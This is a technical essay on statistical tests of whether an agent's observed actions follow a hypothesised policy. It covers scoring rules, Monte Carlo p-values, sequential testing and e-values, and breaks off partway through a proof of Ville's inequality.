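This settles a question left open by Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, who thought it unclear whether a perfect score exists in general. The journal version of their paper still lists the feasibility of perfect scores as an open problem. The averaged quadratic score is perfect, except that it unavoidably gives the same score to two policies that differ only after histories the interaction never reaches. Waghmare and Ziegel state a general theorem that if a forecast may depend on prior information, a strictly proper rule gives its best expected score only to a forecast that is correct for almost every value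 of that information. Here the prior information is the history, so the forecast must be correct on the histories that actually occur.

The quadratic score also lies between −2 and 0, so it satisfies the assumption of bounded scores in Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's analysis of how the test statistic behaves in long interactions. The logarithmic score, log p(a), is strictly proper too, but it falls to minus infinity if the agent takes an action that has probability zero under the hypothesised policy.

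Total variation is the distance behind z₃ and is often used to set a tolerance. Waghmare and Ziegel note that no proper scoring rule penalises a wrong forecast by exactly its total variation distance from the truth. An observer therefore cannot get the agent's total variation distance from π* directly from a proper score.

### What gives a score power

It would be natural to conclude that the observer should simply use a strictly proper rule. But propriety concerns a contest between hypotheses over the same actions. The test involves only one hypothesis, and asks whether the actions came from it. What matters is whether an agent with some other policy π would get a different score against the same π*:

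E[z(a, π*)] with actions from π ≠ E[z(a, π*)] with actions from π*.

For an additive score, the gap in each round is

Σₐ [π(a | Hₜ) − π*(a | Hₜ)] sₜ(a),

where sₜ(a) is the term that action a would earn in that round. If these gaps average out to something clearly different from zero, the test will eventually reject. If they average zero, the score gives little or no help against that agent, however long the interaction lasts.

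In this setting the quadratic score has no advantage over the linear score, which is improper, because tests based on the two scores make exactly the same decisions. The term that makes the quadratic score proper, −Σ_b p(b)², depends only on the hypothesis. The observer uses the same hypothesised probabilities to score the observed actions and the actions drawn from π*, so this term cancels when the two scores are compared, leaving twice the difference in the linear score.

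z₁ is closely related. In any given round it too is a constant times the probability of the action taken, so z₁, the spherical score and the quadratic score differ in the test only in how much weight they give to each round. z₁ gives more weight to rounds in which π* spreads its probability over many actions. If π* gives twenty actions about 0.05 each, the quadratic terms in that round differ by only a few hundredths, while the z₁ terms can still differ substantially. An observer that expects many such rounds may reasonably prefer z₁, although it isn't consistent.

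The table gives the long-run averages of five scores in three cases. The number before each arrow is for an agent that follows π*, and the number after it is for an agent that deviates.

| π* and the deviating agent | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | Quadratic | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π* gives three actions 1/3 each; the agent always plays the first | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0.333 | −0.667 → −0.667 | −1.099 → −1.099 |
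| π* alternates between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9); the agent does the reverse | 0.911 → 0.200 | 0.856 → 0.344 | 1 → 1 | −0.180 → −1.460 | −0.325 → −2.083 |
| π* gives (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) in every round; the agent plays with probabilities (0.467, 0, 0.533) | 0.767 → 0.767 | 0.820 → 0.832 | 1 → 0.833 | −0.540 → −0.540 | −0.898 → −0.834 |

When π* is uniform, every action has the same probability, so any score that depends only on the probability of the action taken is constant. The agent can play the first action a thousand times in a row without changing z₁, z₂, the quadratic score or the logarithmic score. Only z₃ is affected, because it depends on which action the agent took.

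Some particle physicists had the same problem when they judged how well a model fitted their data by the value of the likelihood, which amounts to using the logarithmic score. In his 2003 conference paper *Pitfalls of Goodness-of-Fit from Likelihood*, Heinrich calls this method "simple, neat, and wrong". He explains that the likelihood of the data under a model measures how much better that model does than a flat distribution. When the model is itself flat, this compares two identical hypotheses, so the result is the same for all data.

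The difficulty also appears in algebra due to the statistician David Spiegelhalter, which *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* applies to prediction models. For an outcome y that is either 0 or 1 and a predicted probability p, the squared error splits into two parts:

(y − p)² = (y − p)(1 − 2p) + p(1 − p).

If the predictions are correct, (y − p)(1 − 2p) averages zero, so a persistent departure from zero is evidence against them. The other part of the squared error, p(1 − p), doesn't depend on the outcome. When p = 0.5, the factor 1 − 2p is zero, so the squared error is 0.25 whatever the outcome.

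The alternating case has the opposite result. An agent that reverses the hypothesised pattern chooses the unlikely action in nine rounds out of ten, so z₁ falls from 0.911 to 0.2. But it still plays each action half the time overall. After any even number of rounds, its action counts have the same distribution as a faithful agent's, and so does z₃. After an odd number of rounds the distributions differ, but the difference soon becomes negligible.

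In the last row, the agent never plays action 2, yet its average z₁ equals a faithful agent's. Its z₁ terms also vary less from round to round, with a variance of 0.062 instead of 0.090. In a long interaction, it is therefore less likely to get an unusual z₁, and the test rejects it less often than it rejects a faithful agent. Heinrich calls such distributions "impostors". In his example, the hypothesis is an exponential distribution with mean 1, but the data come from a triangular distribution with the same mean. The triangular data pass the likelihood check more often than exponential data do.

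Any single additive score has impostors of this kind. With three actions, two numbers specify the agent's probabilities in a round, because the third follows from them. An additive score's expected value fixes only one combination of the two, so a line of other policies shares it. With more actions, an agent has more ways to deviate without changing the expected score. Even with two actions, gaps from π* can cancel across rounds. If π* gives the likelier action probability 0.9 every time, an agent that plays it with probability 1 in odd rounds and 0.8 in even rounds has the same expected z₁ as one that follows π*.

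### Scores that are too high

The condition for power is a difference in either direction, so a surprisingly good score also counts against π*. For example, Pawel and Held (2020), in *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies*, examined forecasts of whether repeated scientific experiments would give statistically significant results. For 21 social science experiments, a prediction market had a mean squared error of 0.114, much lower than the best statistical model's 0.272. A test based on Spiegelhalter's algebra still gave the market a p-value of 0.044, because its error was lower than its own probabilities implied. The market had separated the successes from the failures completely, but its probabilities were too cautious. Pawel and Held regard this result as only weak evidence that the probabilities were wrong.

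An agent can also deviate from π* by acting more predictably. If π* gives one action probability 0.9 and the agent always plays it, z₁ rises from an expected 0.911 to 1. An observer that rejected π* only for low scores would never detect this deviation. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy use the absolute value of their test statistic, so in principle their test can reject π* when scores are either too high or too low.

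This helps with the cycling rock-paper-scissors player, whose z₃ against the one-third hypothesis returns to 1 every three rounds. A faithful agent usually scores lower. After 60 rounds, its z₃ would average about 0.93 and would equal 1, which requires exactly 20 of each move, only about 1.4% of the time.

A score designed for the purpose does far better. A score function can use the whole sequence of actions, so the observer could count how often the player repeats its previous move. The one-third hypothesis predicts about 20 repeats in 60 rounds, but there are none in a strict cycle. The probability that a player following the hypothesis would go 60 rounds without a repeat is less than one in ten billion.

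### Combining and weighting scores

Using both z₁ and z₃ makes sense because they fail in different cases. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy justify combining scores by considering the set of hypotheses that maximise each score's expected value. If every score is consistent, the true policy is in all of these sets, and adding another score can only shrink their overlap. But their scores are not all consistent. If the true probabilities are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, only the uniform hypothesis maximises the expected value of z₁, and the same is true of z₂.

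The argument works if it is about agents instead. Each score defines a set of agents whose expected score against π* is the same as a faithful agent's. A faithful agent belongs to this set whether or not the score is consistent. Each further score can exclude other agents from the set. In the last row of the table, for instance, z₃ excludes the impostor that z₁ does not.

This reasoning assumes that the observer looks at each score separately. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy say that they want to do this, because merging the scores into one could lose information. Their formula, however, takes the difference between the two sets of actions on each score, multiplies it by a weight wₖ, and adds up the results:

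Σₖ wₖ [zₖ(a, π*) − zₖ(â, π*)],

where â stands for actions drawn from π*. With fixed weights, this is the same as first forming the single score Σₖ wₖ zₖ and then taking the difference. The combination therefore has impostors of its own. The journal version omits the remark about losing information but keeps the formula.

The loss can be substantial. Suppose π* gives probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 in every round, and the agent plays action 3 whenever it should have played action 2, so its probabilities are 0.3, 0 and 0.7. In the long run, z₁ rises from 0.767 to 0.850, z₂ rises from 0.820 to 0.842, and z₃ falls from 1 to 0.9. Each change alone would be detectable in a long enough interaction. With equal weights, which Albrecht and Ramamoorthy use in most of their experiments, the rises and the fall almost cancel, so the combined score changes by only about 0.002.

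An observer can avoid this by testing each score separately. With three scores, it would run each test at a significance level of α/3, which keeps the total probability of a false rejection at or below α but sets a stricter threshold for each score. Separate testing is worthwhile when the observer suspects that a deviation will push scores in opposite directions, and less so when it expects them to move together.

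If the observer does add the scores, it should account for how much each one varies. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy require all the scores to lie within the same bounds, but scores with the same bounds can vary by very different amounts. When π* gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, a z₁ term has a standard deviation of 0.30 and a z₂ term only 0.066. With equal weights, random variation in z₁ can easily hide a meaningful change in z₂. The observer knows π*, so it can calculate each score's standard deviation in advance and divide the score by it.

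Weights may also vary during the interaction. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy try two schemes: truemax, which at each moment gives all the weight to the score with the largest absolute difference, and truemin, which gives it to the score with the smallest. Their effect on accuracy depends on which scores the observer combines. Truemax prevents differences on separate scores from cancelling at the same moment, although differences of opposite sign can still cancel over time. Under any scheme, the observer must apply the same rule to the actions it draws from π*. If it chose the weights after seeing which score made the agent look worst, then used those weights for the comparison, it would reject faithful agents too often.

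Observers can also give some rounds more weight than others. Waghmare and Ziegel describe many proposals for adapting scoring rules to the outcomes or forecasts that matter most in an application. An auditor of a trading program might give ten times the usual weight to rounds in which the program could place a large order. A strictly proper rule remains strictly proper if the weight is positive and depends only on the history before the action, because multiplying the score by a positive constant does not change which forecast is best. The weighted score is more sensitive to deviations in the heavily weighted rounds and less sensitive to deviations elsewhere.

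## Building the test statistic and its reference distribution

In the five-round example, agent 2's z₁ is 0.470, while an agent that followed π* would average 0.813. Whether that gap is surprising depends on how much z₁ varies among agents that follow π*. To find out, the observer can draw actions from π*, score them in the same way and see where the observed score falls among the results. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy turned this into an algorithm that runs once per round.

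### The 2015 algorithm

The algorithm keeps one sequence of the agent's real actions, one sequence of comparison actions and N sequences of simulated actions. After the agent acts in round t, the observer takes these steps:

1. Add the agent's action aₜ to the observed sequence.
2. Draw one action âₜ from the probabilities π*(a | Hₜ) and add it to the comparison sequence.
3. Draw N more actions from the same probabilities and add one to each simulated sequence.
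4. Compute the test statistic for each simulated sequence by comparing its scores with those of the comparison sequence.
5. Fit a skew-normal distribution to the N results and find its mode, the point where the curve is highest.
6. Compute the test statistic for the observed sequence in the same way.
7. Divide the height of the fitted curve at the observed value by its height at the mode. Reject π* if the result is below α.

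In round t, the observer draws each simulated action from the probabilities that π* assigns given the real history Hₜ, even if earlier actions in that simulated sequence differ from the agent's. The observer therefore never has to guess how others would have responded to actions that the agent did not take.

The test statistic compares two sequences prefix by prefix, where a prefix is the first k actions of a sequence:

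T(a, â) = (1/t) Σₖ [z(a₁…aₖ) − z(â₁…âₖ)], for k from 1 to t.

The skew-normal distribution is a bell curve that can lean to one side. Its density at x is (2/ω) φ(u) Φ(βu), where u = (x − ξ)/ω, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The parameters ξ, ω and β control the location, width and lean, and β = 0 gives an ordinary normal curve. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy chose this family because the statistic's distribution can be far from normal early in an interaction. In one example with ten actions and z₂ as the score, a skew-normal curve fitted to 100 simulated values after ten rounds closely matched a histogram of 10,000 values. They report that normal and Student's t curves fit such cases badly.

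Fitting the curve is the slowest step. With three scores, 20 actions and N = 100, a round took less than a millisecond without it and less than ten milliseconds with it. The observer therefore refits less often as the interaction goes on, waiting roughly √t rounds after a fit in round t and using the old curve in between. With an additive score, this adds little error because the spread of the statistic shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. For example, a curve fitted in round 100 is only about 5% too wide by round 110.

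### Why the comparison sequence cancels

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy present the task as a two-sample problem, which asks whether the same policy produced the observed actions and the comparison actions. But the observer knows π* and can draw from it as often as it likes, so one extra sequence adds nothing. To see this, write A(a) for the average of z(a₁…aₖ) over all prefixes. The statistic is then

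T(a, â) = A(a) − A(â).

The algorithm compares every simulated sequence with the same â, so it subtracts the same number A(â) from the observed value and from all N simulated values. This shifts the values, the fitted curve and its mode equally, so the ratio of heights stays the same. In rounds when the observer refits the curve, the test therefore just compares the observed score with N simulated scores.

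When the observer combines several scores, the cancellation requires fixed weights. Under truemax, which gives all the weight to the score that differs most from the comparison sequence, the choice of â affects the result.

With fixed weights, the cancellation is fortunate. The p-value that the algorithm is meant to approximate is the probability that |T(ã, â)| ≥ |T(a, â)|, where ã is a simulated sequence. As written, this definition measures how extreme a score is by its distance from the comparison score. Suppose the simulated scores are roughly normal and the comparison score is one standard deviation above their mean. If an agent's score is three standard deviations above the mean, it is only two from the comparison score. A faithful agent's score would be at least that far away with probability 0.16, so the observer would not reject the hypothesised policy. Measured from the mean, the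 same score has a two-sided p-value of 0.0027.

### Early rounds count most

With an additive score, z(a₁…aₖ) is the average of the first k terms. The term from round r appears in every prefix of length r or more, and its weight in a prefix of length k is 1/k. Its weight in A(a) is therefore

(1/t) (1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/t) ≈ ln(t/r)/t.

A plain mean would give each of the t rounds a weight of 1/t. After 100 rounds of the algorithm, the first action has a weight of 0.0519 and the last 0.0001, so the first counts about 519 times as much. In a long interaction, the first tenth of the rounds gets about a third of the total weight, and the second half gets about 15%.

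Uneven weights also make the statistic noisier. If the terms are uncorrelated and each has variance v, the variance of the prefix average is exactly

(v/t) (2 − hₜ/t), where hₜ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t.

The variance of the prefix average approaches 2v/t, twice that of the plain mean. An agent that deviates in the same way in every round shifts both averages equally, so the observer needs about twice as many rounds to detect the deviation from the prefix average as from the plain mean.

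The loss is much larger if the deviation starts late. If the agent follows π* for the first half of the interaction and then deviates steadily, the plain mean shifts by half the per-round gap, while the prefix average shifts by only 15% of it and has 1.4 times the standard deviation. With the prefix average, the observer would need about 21 times as many rounds to get the same ratio of shift to standard deviation. The prefix average does better only against deviations concentrated near the beginning. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy give no reason for averaging over prefixes, and an observer worried about agents that change later should use the ordinary score of the whole sequence, z(a₁…aₜ).

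### When the statistic is approximately normal

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy argue that the fluctuations of T eventually follow a normal distribution if the scores are bounded. They apply a central limit theorem for independent variables with different distributions to the differences Tₖ = z(a₁…aₖ) − z(â₁…âₖ). They say these differences are independent because the outcome of one has no effect on another. But the prefixes overlap, so T₉₉ and T₁₀₀ have 99 rounds in common. Their correlation is 0.995 if the score is additive and its terms are uncorrelated and equally variable.

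Albrecht and colleagues divide the sum of the Tₖ by the standard deviation it would have if the Tₖ were independent, and conclude that the result approaches a normal distribution with variance 1. Because the prefixes overlap, the variance is instead (2t − hₜ)/hₜ, which is about 38 after 100 rounds and about 2,000 after 10,000 rounds, and grows without limit. The argument would work if the observer had new sequences for every prefix, but the algorithm keeps extending the same ones. They repeat the argument in the journal version.

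For additive scores there is a sound route to a similar conclusion. Let sᵣ(a) be the term that action a would earn in round r, and subtract from the agent's term the average that π* predicts:

dᵣ = sᵣ(aᵣ) − Σₐ π*(a | Hᵣ) sᵣ(a).

If the agent follows π*, dᵣ has an expected value of zero whatever happened in earlier rounds, so the running total of these differences is a martingale. The differences need not be independent, since the agent's earlier actions can affect the variance of later differences.

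Statisticians met the same problem when they tested forecasts made one after another, such as daily probabilities of rain. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating probability forecasts*, describe a test that Françoise Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Philip Dawid published in 1993. Let qᵢ be the forecast probability of event i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecasts are correct, then under certain conditions

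Σ ξᵢ (yᵢ − qᵢ) / √(Σ ξᵢ² qᵢ(1 − qᵢ))

approaches a standard normal distribution. The weights ξᵢ may depend on anything known before event i. The corresponding statistic for an agent's actions is

Z = Σ dᵣ / √(Σ vᵣ),

where vᵣ is the variance of the round r term under π*. The observer can calculate Z without simulating anything. For z₁ in the five-round example, the dᵣ add up to −1.712 and the vᵣ to 0.342, so Z is −2.93. The normal distribution gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0017, although five rounds are too few to trust it.

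Lai and colleagues require the average variance per round to settle to a fixed positive number. To see why this matters, suppose the agent chooses each action by tossing a fair coin until the Z of its own tosses reaches 2 or −2, and then always plays action A. Chance alone will bring Z that far sooner or later. After that, the agent's actions are certain under π*, so every later dᵣ and vᵣ is zero and Z never changes. An observer who tests only once, after a very long interaction, will almost always reject this true hypothesis at the 0.05 level.

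*Prequential probability* (Dawid and Vovk, 1999) describes a version of the test that avoids this problem. The observer fixes a total variance B in advance, waits until the sum of the vᵣ first reaches B, and only then compares Σ dᵣ/√B with the normal distribution. If the term is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, each toss of a fair coin has variance 1/4, so B = 25 means waiting for 100 tosses. If the agent stops tossing before then, the observer reaches no verdict.

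The frequency score z₃ is not additive and need not become normal. With two actions, z₃ is 1 minus the absolute difference between the observed frequency of the first action and its average hypothesised probability. For a faithful agent, this difference is usually close to normal around zero in a long interaction. Because z₃ uses the absolute value, its distribution is concentrated just below 1, with a tail only towards lower values. More rounds narrow the distribution but don't make it symmetric, and averaging over prefixes doesn't remove the skew either.

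Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's algorithm does not depend on the proof, because it simulates the statistic and fits a curve to the results. The error matters mainly to an observer who wants to skip the simulation and use a normal distribution.

### The density ratio is not a p-value

The algorithm's final step has a more direct effect on the false alarm rate. On a skewed curve, it isn't obvious which values on the other side of the peak count as equally extreme, and the area under the tail of a skew-normal curve has no simple formula. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy avoid both problems by using the ratio of heights as an approximate p-value. But this ratio is not a probability, whereas a p-value is the probability of a range of outcomes.

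We can calculate the size of the error for a normal curve. The ratio at x standard deviations from the mode is exp(−x²/2), so it falls below α when x exceeds √(−2 ln α).

| Nominal level | Rejects beyond | Actual false rejection rate | Cut-off for the ratio that would give the nominal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.03 standard deviations | 0.24% | 0.036 |
| 0.05 | 2.45 standard deviations | 1.4% | 0.147 |

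Skewed curves in the same family give similar rates, about 0.25% at the nominal 0.01 level. The test therefore raises fewer false alarms than its nominal level implies, but it also misses more deviations. Suppose a deviating agent's average score is three standard deviations from a faithful agent's, with the same spread. A correctly calibrated test at the 0.01 level would reject π* about two-thirds of the time, while the density-ratio test would reject it about half the time.

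These figures assume that the fitted curve is exactly right. With few simulated sequences, errors in the fit raise the false alarm rate. If the observer fitted an ordinary normal curve to only ten simulated scores, it would reject a faithful agent about 2.3% of the time at the nominal 0.01 level. With 50 simulated scores, the rate would be about 0.45%. The actual false alarm rate thus depends on N as well as α, and estimating the skew adds more uncertainty.

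### Ranking the observed score

A Monte Carlo test dispenses with the curve. The observer counts how many simulated scores are at least as extreme as the observed one. If there are b of them, the p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(N + 1).

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, trace the idea to George Barnard in 1963. If the null hypothesis is true and the simulated scores come from the same distribution as the observed one, the observed score is one of N + 1 interchangeable values. Without ties, it is equally likely to have any rank, so it is among the k most extreme with probability k/(N + 1). Ties can only make the p-value larger. The argument works for any score and any shape of distribution, after any number of rounds.

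*Goodness-of-fit tests for spatial point processes* (2025) gives the smallest useful case. With 19 simulations, a test at the 0.05 level rejects only if the observed value is more extreme than all 19. The p-value can never be smaller than 1/(N + 1), so the observer needs at least 99 simulated sequences to reach 0.01. (Monte Carlo tests reject when the p-value is at or below α.)

It may seem more natural to estimate the p-value by the simple fraction b/N. Phipson and Smyth show that this rejects true hypotheses too often. If the scores have no ties, the false rejection rate is

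(⌊Nα⌋ + 1)/(N + 1),

where ⌊Nα⌋ is Nα rounded down. With N = 50 and α = 0.01, this is 1/51, almost twice the intended rate. The problem is worse when someone runs many tests. With 1,000 simulations for each of 30,000 genes, b/N would be exactly zero for about 30 genes even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for the number of tests could remove those false findings.

The fitted curve has one advantage over ranking: it extrapolates beyond the most extreme simulated score. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used N = 50 in most of their experiments, so with ranks they could never have rejected at the 0.01 level. Extrapolation would be worth its inaccuracy if simulation were slow, but by their timings, most of the time went into fitting the curve. An observer that skipped the fit could probably simulate several hundred more sequences in the same time.

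To detect scores that are too high as well as too low, the observer can rank them by their distance from a central value. If the score is additive, the observer can calculate its expected value under π* and use that as the central value. If it uses an average of the simulated scores instead, it should include the observed score in the average, because the rank argument requires treating all N + 1 scores alike.

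### An exact p-value for the five rounds

The five-round example is small enough to need no simulation. Suppose π* assigns the listed probabilities in each round regardless of agent 2's earlier actions. Then there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 162 possible sequences, where the factor for round 4 is 2 because one action has probability zero. Agent 2's z₁ terms add up to 2.352, and only eight sequences have a total that low.

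| Actions in rounds 1 to 5 | Total of z₁ terms | Probability under π* |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 2, 2, 2 | 1.876 | 0.00016 |
| 2, 1, 3, 2, 2 | 2.019 | 0.00032 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.076 | 0.00024 |
| 2, 1, 2, 3, 2 | 2.210 | 0.00024 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 | 2.210 | 0.00048 |
| 2, 2, 3, 2, 2 | 2.219 | 0.00048 |
| 2, 1, 3, 3, 2 (observed) | 2.352 | 0.00048 |
| 1, 1, 3, 2, 2 | 2.352 | 0.00096 |

The probabilities add up to 0.00336, so the exact one-sided p-value is about 0.0034 and the observer rejects π* at the 0.01 level. The last sequence ties exactly with the observed one, so a program that missed the tie through a rounding error would report 0.0024 instead.

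The exact value is twice the normal approximation of 0.0017. If the observer averages over prefixes, as the 2015 algorithm does, the same kind of enumeration gives 0.0043. Testing for unusually high scores as well makes no difference here, because even a perfect z₁ of 1 is closer to the expected 0.813 than agent 2's 0.470 is.

On the same five actions, the hit count gave a p-value of about 0.054. The two p-values differ because agent 2 chose the least likely action in three of the five rounds. The hit count treats every miss alike, whereas z₁ also measures how much less likely each action was than the most likely one. An observer that computed both and reported the smaller p-value would reject faithful agents too often, so it has to choose the score before it sees the actions.

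A Monte Carlo test of this example would sometimes fail to reject the hypothesised policy at the 0.01 level. With N = 99, there is a 72% chance that no simulated total is as low as agent 2's, which gives a p-value of 0.01. Otherwise the p-value is at least 0.02. Two observers with identical records could therefore reach different conclusions. With N = 999, more than 99% of runs would reject at that level.

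### Simulating along the real history

The enumeration assumed that agent 2's earlier actions did not affect the later probabilities. Many policies depend on the agent's own past actions, either directly or because other agents respond to them. For these policies, simulated sequences are distributed differently from a real one, because each simulated action is sampled given the agent's actual history rather than the simulated sequence's own history.

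Suppose π* picks one of 1,000 actions at random in round 1 and repeats it forever. The agent follows π* and plays action 7 every time. A simulated sequence starts with its own random action but then continues with 7s, because π* gives action 7 probability 1 after the real history. Let the score be 1 if all the actions in a sequence are equal and 0 otherwise. The agent scores 1, while a simulated sequence scores 1 only if its first action happens to be 7, a 1 in 1,000 chance. With N = 99, the observer gets a p-value of 0.01 about 91% of the time and rejects π* even though the agent is following it.

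Dawid and Vovk discuss a less artificial case, due to the mathematician Theodore Hill. Its trading equivalent is a program that holds either no shares or one share, and tosses a fair coin each round to decide which to hold next. It buys or does nothing when it has no share, and sells or does nothing when it has one. A simulated sequence can contain a purchase in every round in which the real program had no share, so it may buy many times without selling. If the score is the difference between the largest and smallest holdings over 100 rounds, the real program almost always scores 1, while the simulated sequences score about 10 on average, so the observer would again reject a true hypothesis.

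Running π* from the beginning, so that each simulated action follows the earlier simulated ones, would solve both problems. But one argument for keeping to the real history is Dawid and Vovk's weak prequential principle, that a forecaster should be judged only on the forecasts it actually issued and on what happened ("prequential" combines "predictive" and "sequential").

In one of their examples, two forecasters predict a series of numbers, and every number turns out to be 4. After the first round, one forecaster always predicts a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1. The other predicts a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of half the previous number, which is also 2, so their forecasts are identical. Yet if the test statistic is the latest number, the p-value is 0.023 for the first forecaster and 0.00027 for the second, because the second forecaster's overall model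 makes a long run of high numbers unlikely. Drawing from the issued forecasts instead gives 0.023 for both. This method suits the narrower null hypothesis, which concerns only the histories that the interaction reaches.

For additive scores, drawing along the real history is justified in long interactions. Given the real history, the simulated totals have exactly the mean and variance that Z uses, so the martingale theorem applies under the same condition on the variance. In both examples of false rejection, the score depended on combinations of actions from different rounds. The observer can often rewrite such a score as an additive one by judging each simulated action against the real history. For example, it can check whether the action repeats the agent's real previous action, or calculate how many shares the program would hold after making the simulated trade from its real position.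 In the first example, every simulated action after round 1 then counts as a repeat, as the agent's own actions do, and the false rejection disappears.

General results on dependent simulations help less. *Monte Carlo testing* (Barber and Ramdas, 2026) studies simulated copies that depend on the observed data. If the data and each copy are independent draws from the same distribution given some hidden variable, a Monte Carlo p-value falls at or below α with probability at most 2α. This condition requires each copy, taken alone, to have the distribution that the null hypothesis gives the data, and a sequence that starts with action 512 and continues with 7, 7, 7 clearly does not have it.

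The bound of 2α applies to an observer that uses all the actions to update its beliefs about several candidate policies, then draws a candidate from those beliefs and runs it from the beginning. In this case, the hidden variable is the candidate that the agent follows, and the bound holds on average over the observer's initial beliefs.

For scores that cannot be rewritten, the observer has to let each simulated sequence build its own history. A similar method is used to analyse adaptive experiments, where each treatment is chosen based on earlier results. Ham and Qiu (2022), in *Hypothesis Testing in Adaptively Sampled Data*, keep the recorded outcomes fixed and rerun the known treatment rule, so that each new treatment depends on the earlier new treatments. This gives exact p-values because, under their null hypothesis, the treatment being tested has no effect on the outcomes. If the other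 agents and the environment do not react to the agent being tested, the observer can likewise keep their recorded behaviour fixed and rerun π* from round 1.

If the other agents react, their recorded responses no longer fit the simulated actions. *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (Nair and Janson, 2023) handles some experiments where simple re-running fails. It gives each simulated data set a weight based on likelihood ratios, and these weights depend only on the known treatment rule if a certain proportionality condition holds. Without a comparable shortcut, the observer has to simulate the other agents too, and a rejection could then mean that its model of one of them was wrong.

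## Testing continuously without false alarms

A 5% significance level limits the probability of a false alarm in a single test, at a time the observer fixes in advance. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's algorithm instead computes a new p-value after every action and rejects π* whenever the latest one is below α, so each action brings another chance of wrongly rejecting an agent that does follow π*.

In *Repeated significance tests on accumulating data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the probability that a researcher who tests at the 5% level after every observation, and stops at the first significant result, will have rejected a true null hypothesis by a given point. Ludbrook gives their figures in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (2003).

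| Observations so far | Normally distributed data | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |

The rates for coin tosses are lower because a few tosses have only a few possible results. Even five heads in a row give a two-sided p-value of 0.0625, so the researcher cannot reject before the sixth toss. The same rates apply when an observer tests whether an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability.

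If a researcher keeps checking without limit, the probability of a false rejection rises to 1. Suppose the researcher tests the standardised total of normal observations and has not yet rejected. Once the number of observations has grown tenfold, nine-tenths of the data are new, so there is at least a 3.9% chance of a significant result at that point, whatever the earlier data were. The number of observations can keep growing tenfold indefinitely, so a false rejection is eventually certain, although it may take a very long time.

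Statisticians have known this for decades. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) recount in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* that William Feller noticed the practice in research on extrasensory perception in 1940, and that Anscombe called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. The practice remains common. In an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

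### Planning the checks in advance

An observer that knows how many times it will check can use a stricter significance level for every check. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports that, in clinical trials, ten checks at the 5% level raise the false-positive rate to nearly 20%, but using a level of 1.07% for each check brings it back to 5%. For twenty checks, Ludbrook gives a level of 0.8%.

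No fixed level works if the interaction may go on indefinitely. The observer can instead divide α among the checks, which statisticians call alpha spending. The observer might allot half of α to the first check, a quarter to the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds α. With α = 0.05, the tenth check would then require a p-value below 0.00005. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) examines such plans for tests with no set end. The required p-values must eventually become stricter under any such plan, but this can be delayed by reducing the shares more slowly than by half each time.

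Alpha spending is also wasteful when checks are frequent, because it treats each check as a separate risk even though the records at, say, rounds 99 and 100 are almost identical.

### A test designed for constant checking

Abraham Wald developed a test that allows a decision after every observation. Ludbrook says it remained secret during the Second World War because of its value in testing munitions. Wald (1945) made the theory public in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*.

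The test needs a specific alternative policy π′. After each action, the observer updates the likelihood ratio

Mₜ = Πᵣ π′(aᵣ | Hᵣ) / π*(aᵣ | Hᵣ), for r from 1 to t.

The test rejects π* if the ratio reaches an upper threshold of about (1 − β)/α, and accepts π* if the ratio falls to a lower threshold of about β/(1 − α), where β is the accepted probability of missing an agent that follows π′. The observer keeps watching while the ratio is between the thresholds. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the thresholds are 90 and about 0.1. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true.

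An observer monitoring an agent often has no reason to accept π* and stop watching, so it can drop the lower threshold and reject π* if the ratio ever reaches 1/α. The probability of a false alarm is then at most α, however long the interaction lasts. This guarantee extends beyond likelihood ratios, and the general argument is easiest to follow as a betting game.

### Why fair bets give a valid test

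In the game that Ramdas and colleagues describe, the observer starts with one unit of imaginary money. Before each action, it places a bet on what the agent will do, at odds that would be fair if π* were correct. If the agent then takes action a, the bet multiplies the observer's money by a factor Eₜ(a). The factors must not be negative, and must satisfy

Σₐ π*(a | Hₜ) Eₜ(a) ≤ 1.

An e-value is a non-negative quantity whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1. The observer stakes all its money in every round, so its wealth after t rounds is the product of the factors so far. Under π*, no betting strategy makes money on average, so large wealth is evidence against π*.

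The running wealth is an e-process: its expected value is at most 1 whenever the observer chooses to stop, even if that choice depends on the evidence so far. The observer rejects π* when its wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level and 100 at the 1% level. Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits the probability that this ever happens to a faithful agent. The proof takes four steps:

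1. Suppose the agent follows π*. After any history, the next factor averages at most 1, so the observer's wealth is not expected to grow. It starts at 1, so its expected value after n rounds is at most 1.
2. Now let the observer stop betting as soon as its wealth reaches 1/α, and keep the money. Not betting is the same as using a factor of 1, so its expected wealth after n rounds is still at most 1.
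3. Let P be the probability that the observer has stopped by round n. With probability P it holds at least 1/α, and it never holds less than zero, so its expected wealth is at least P/α.
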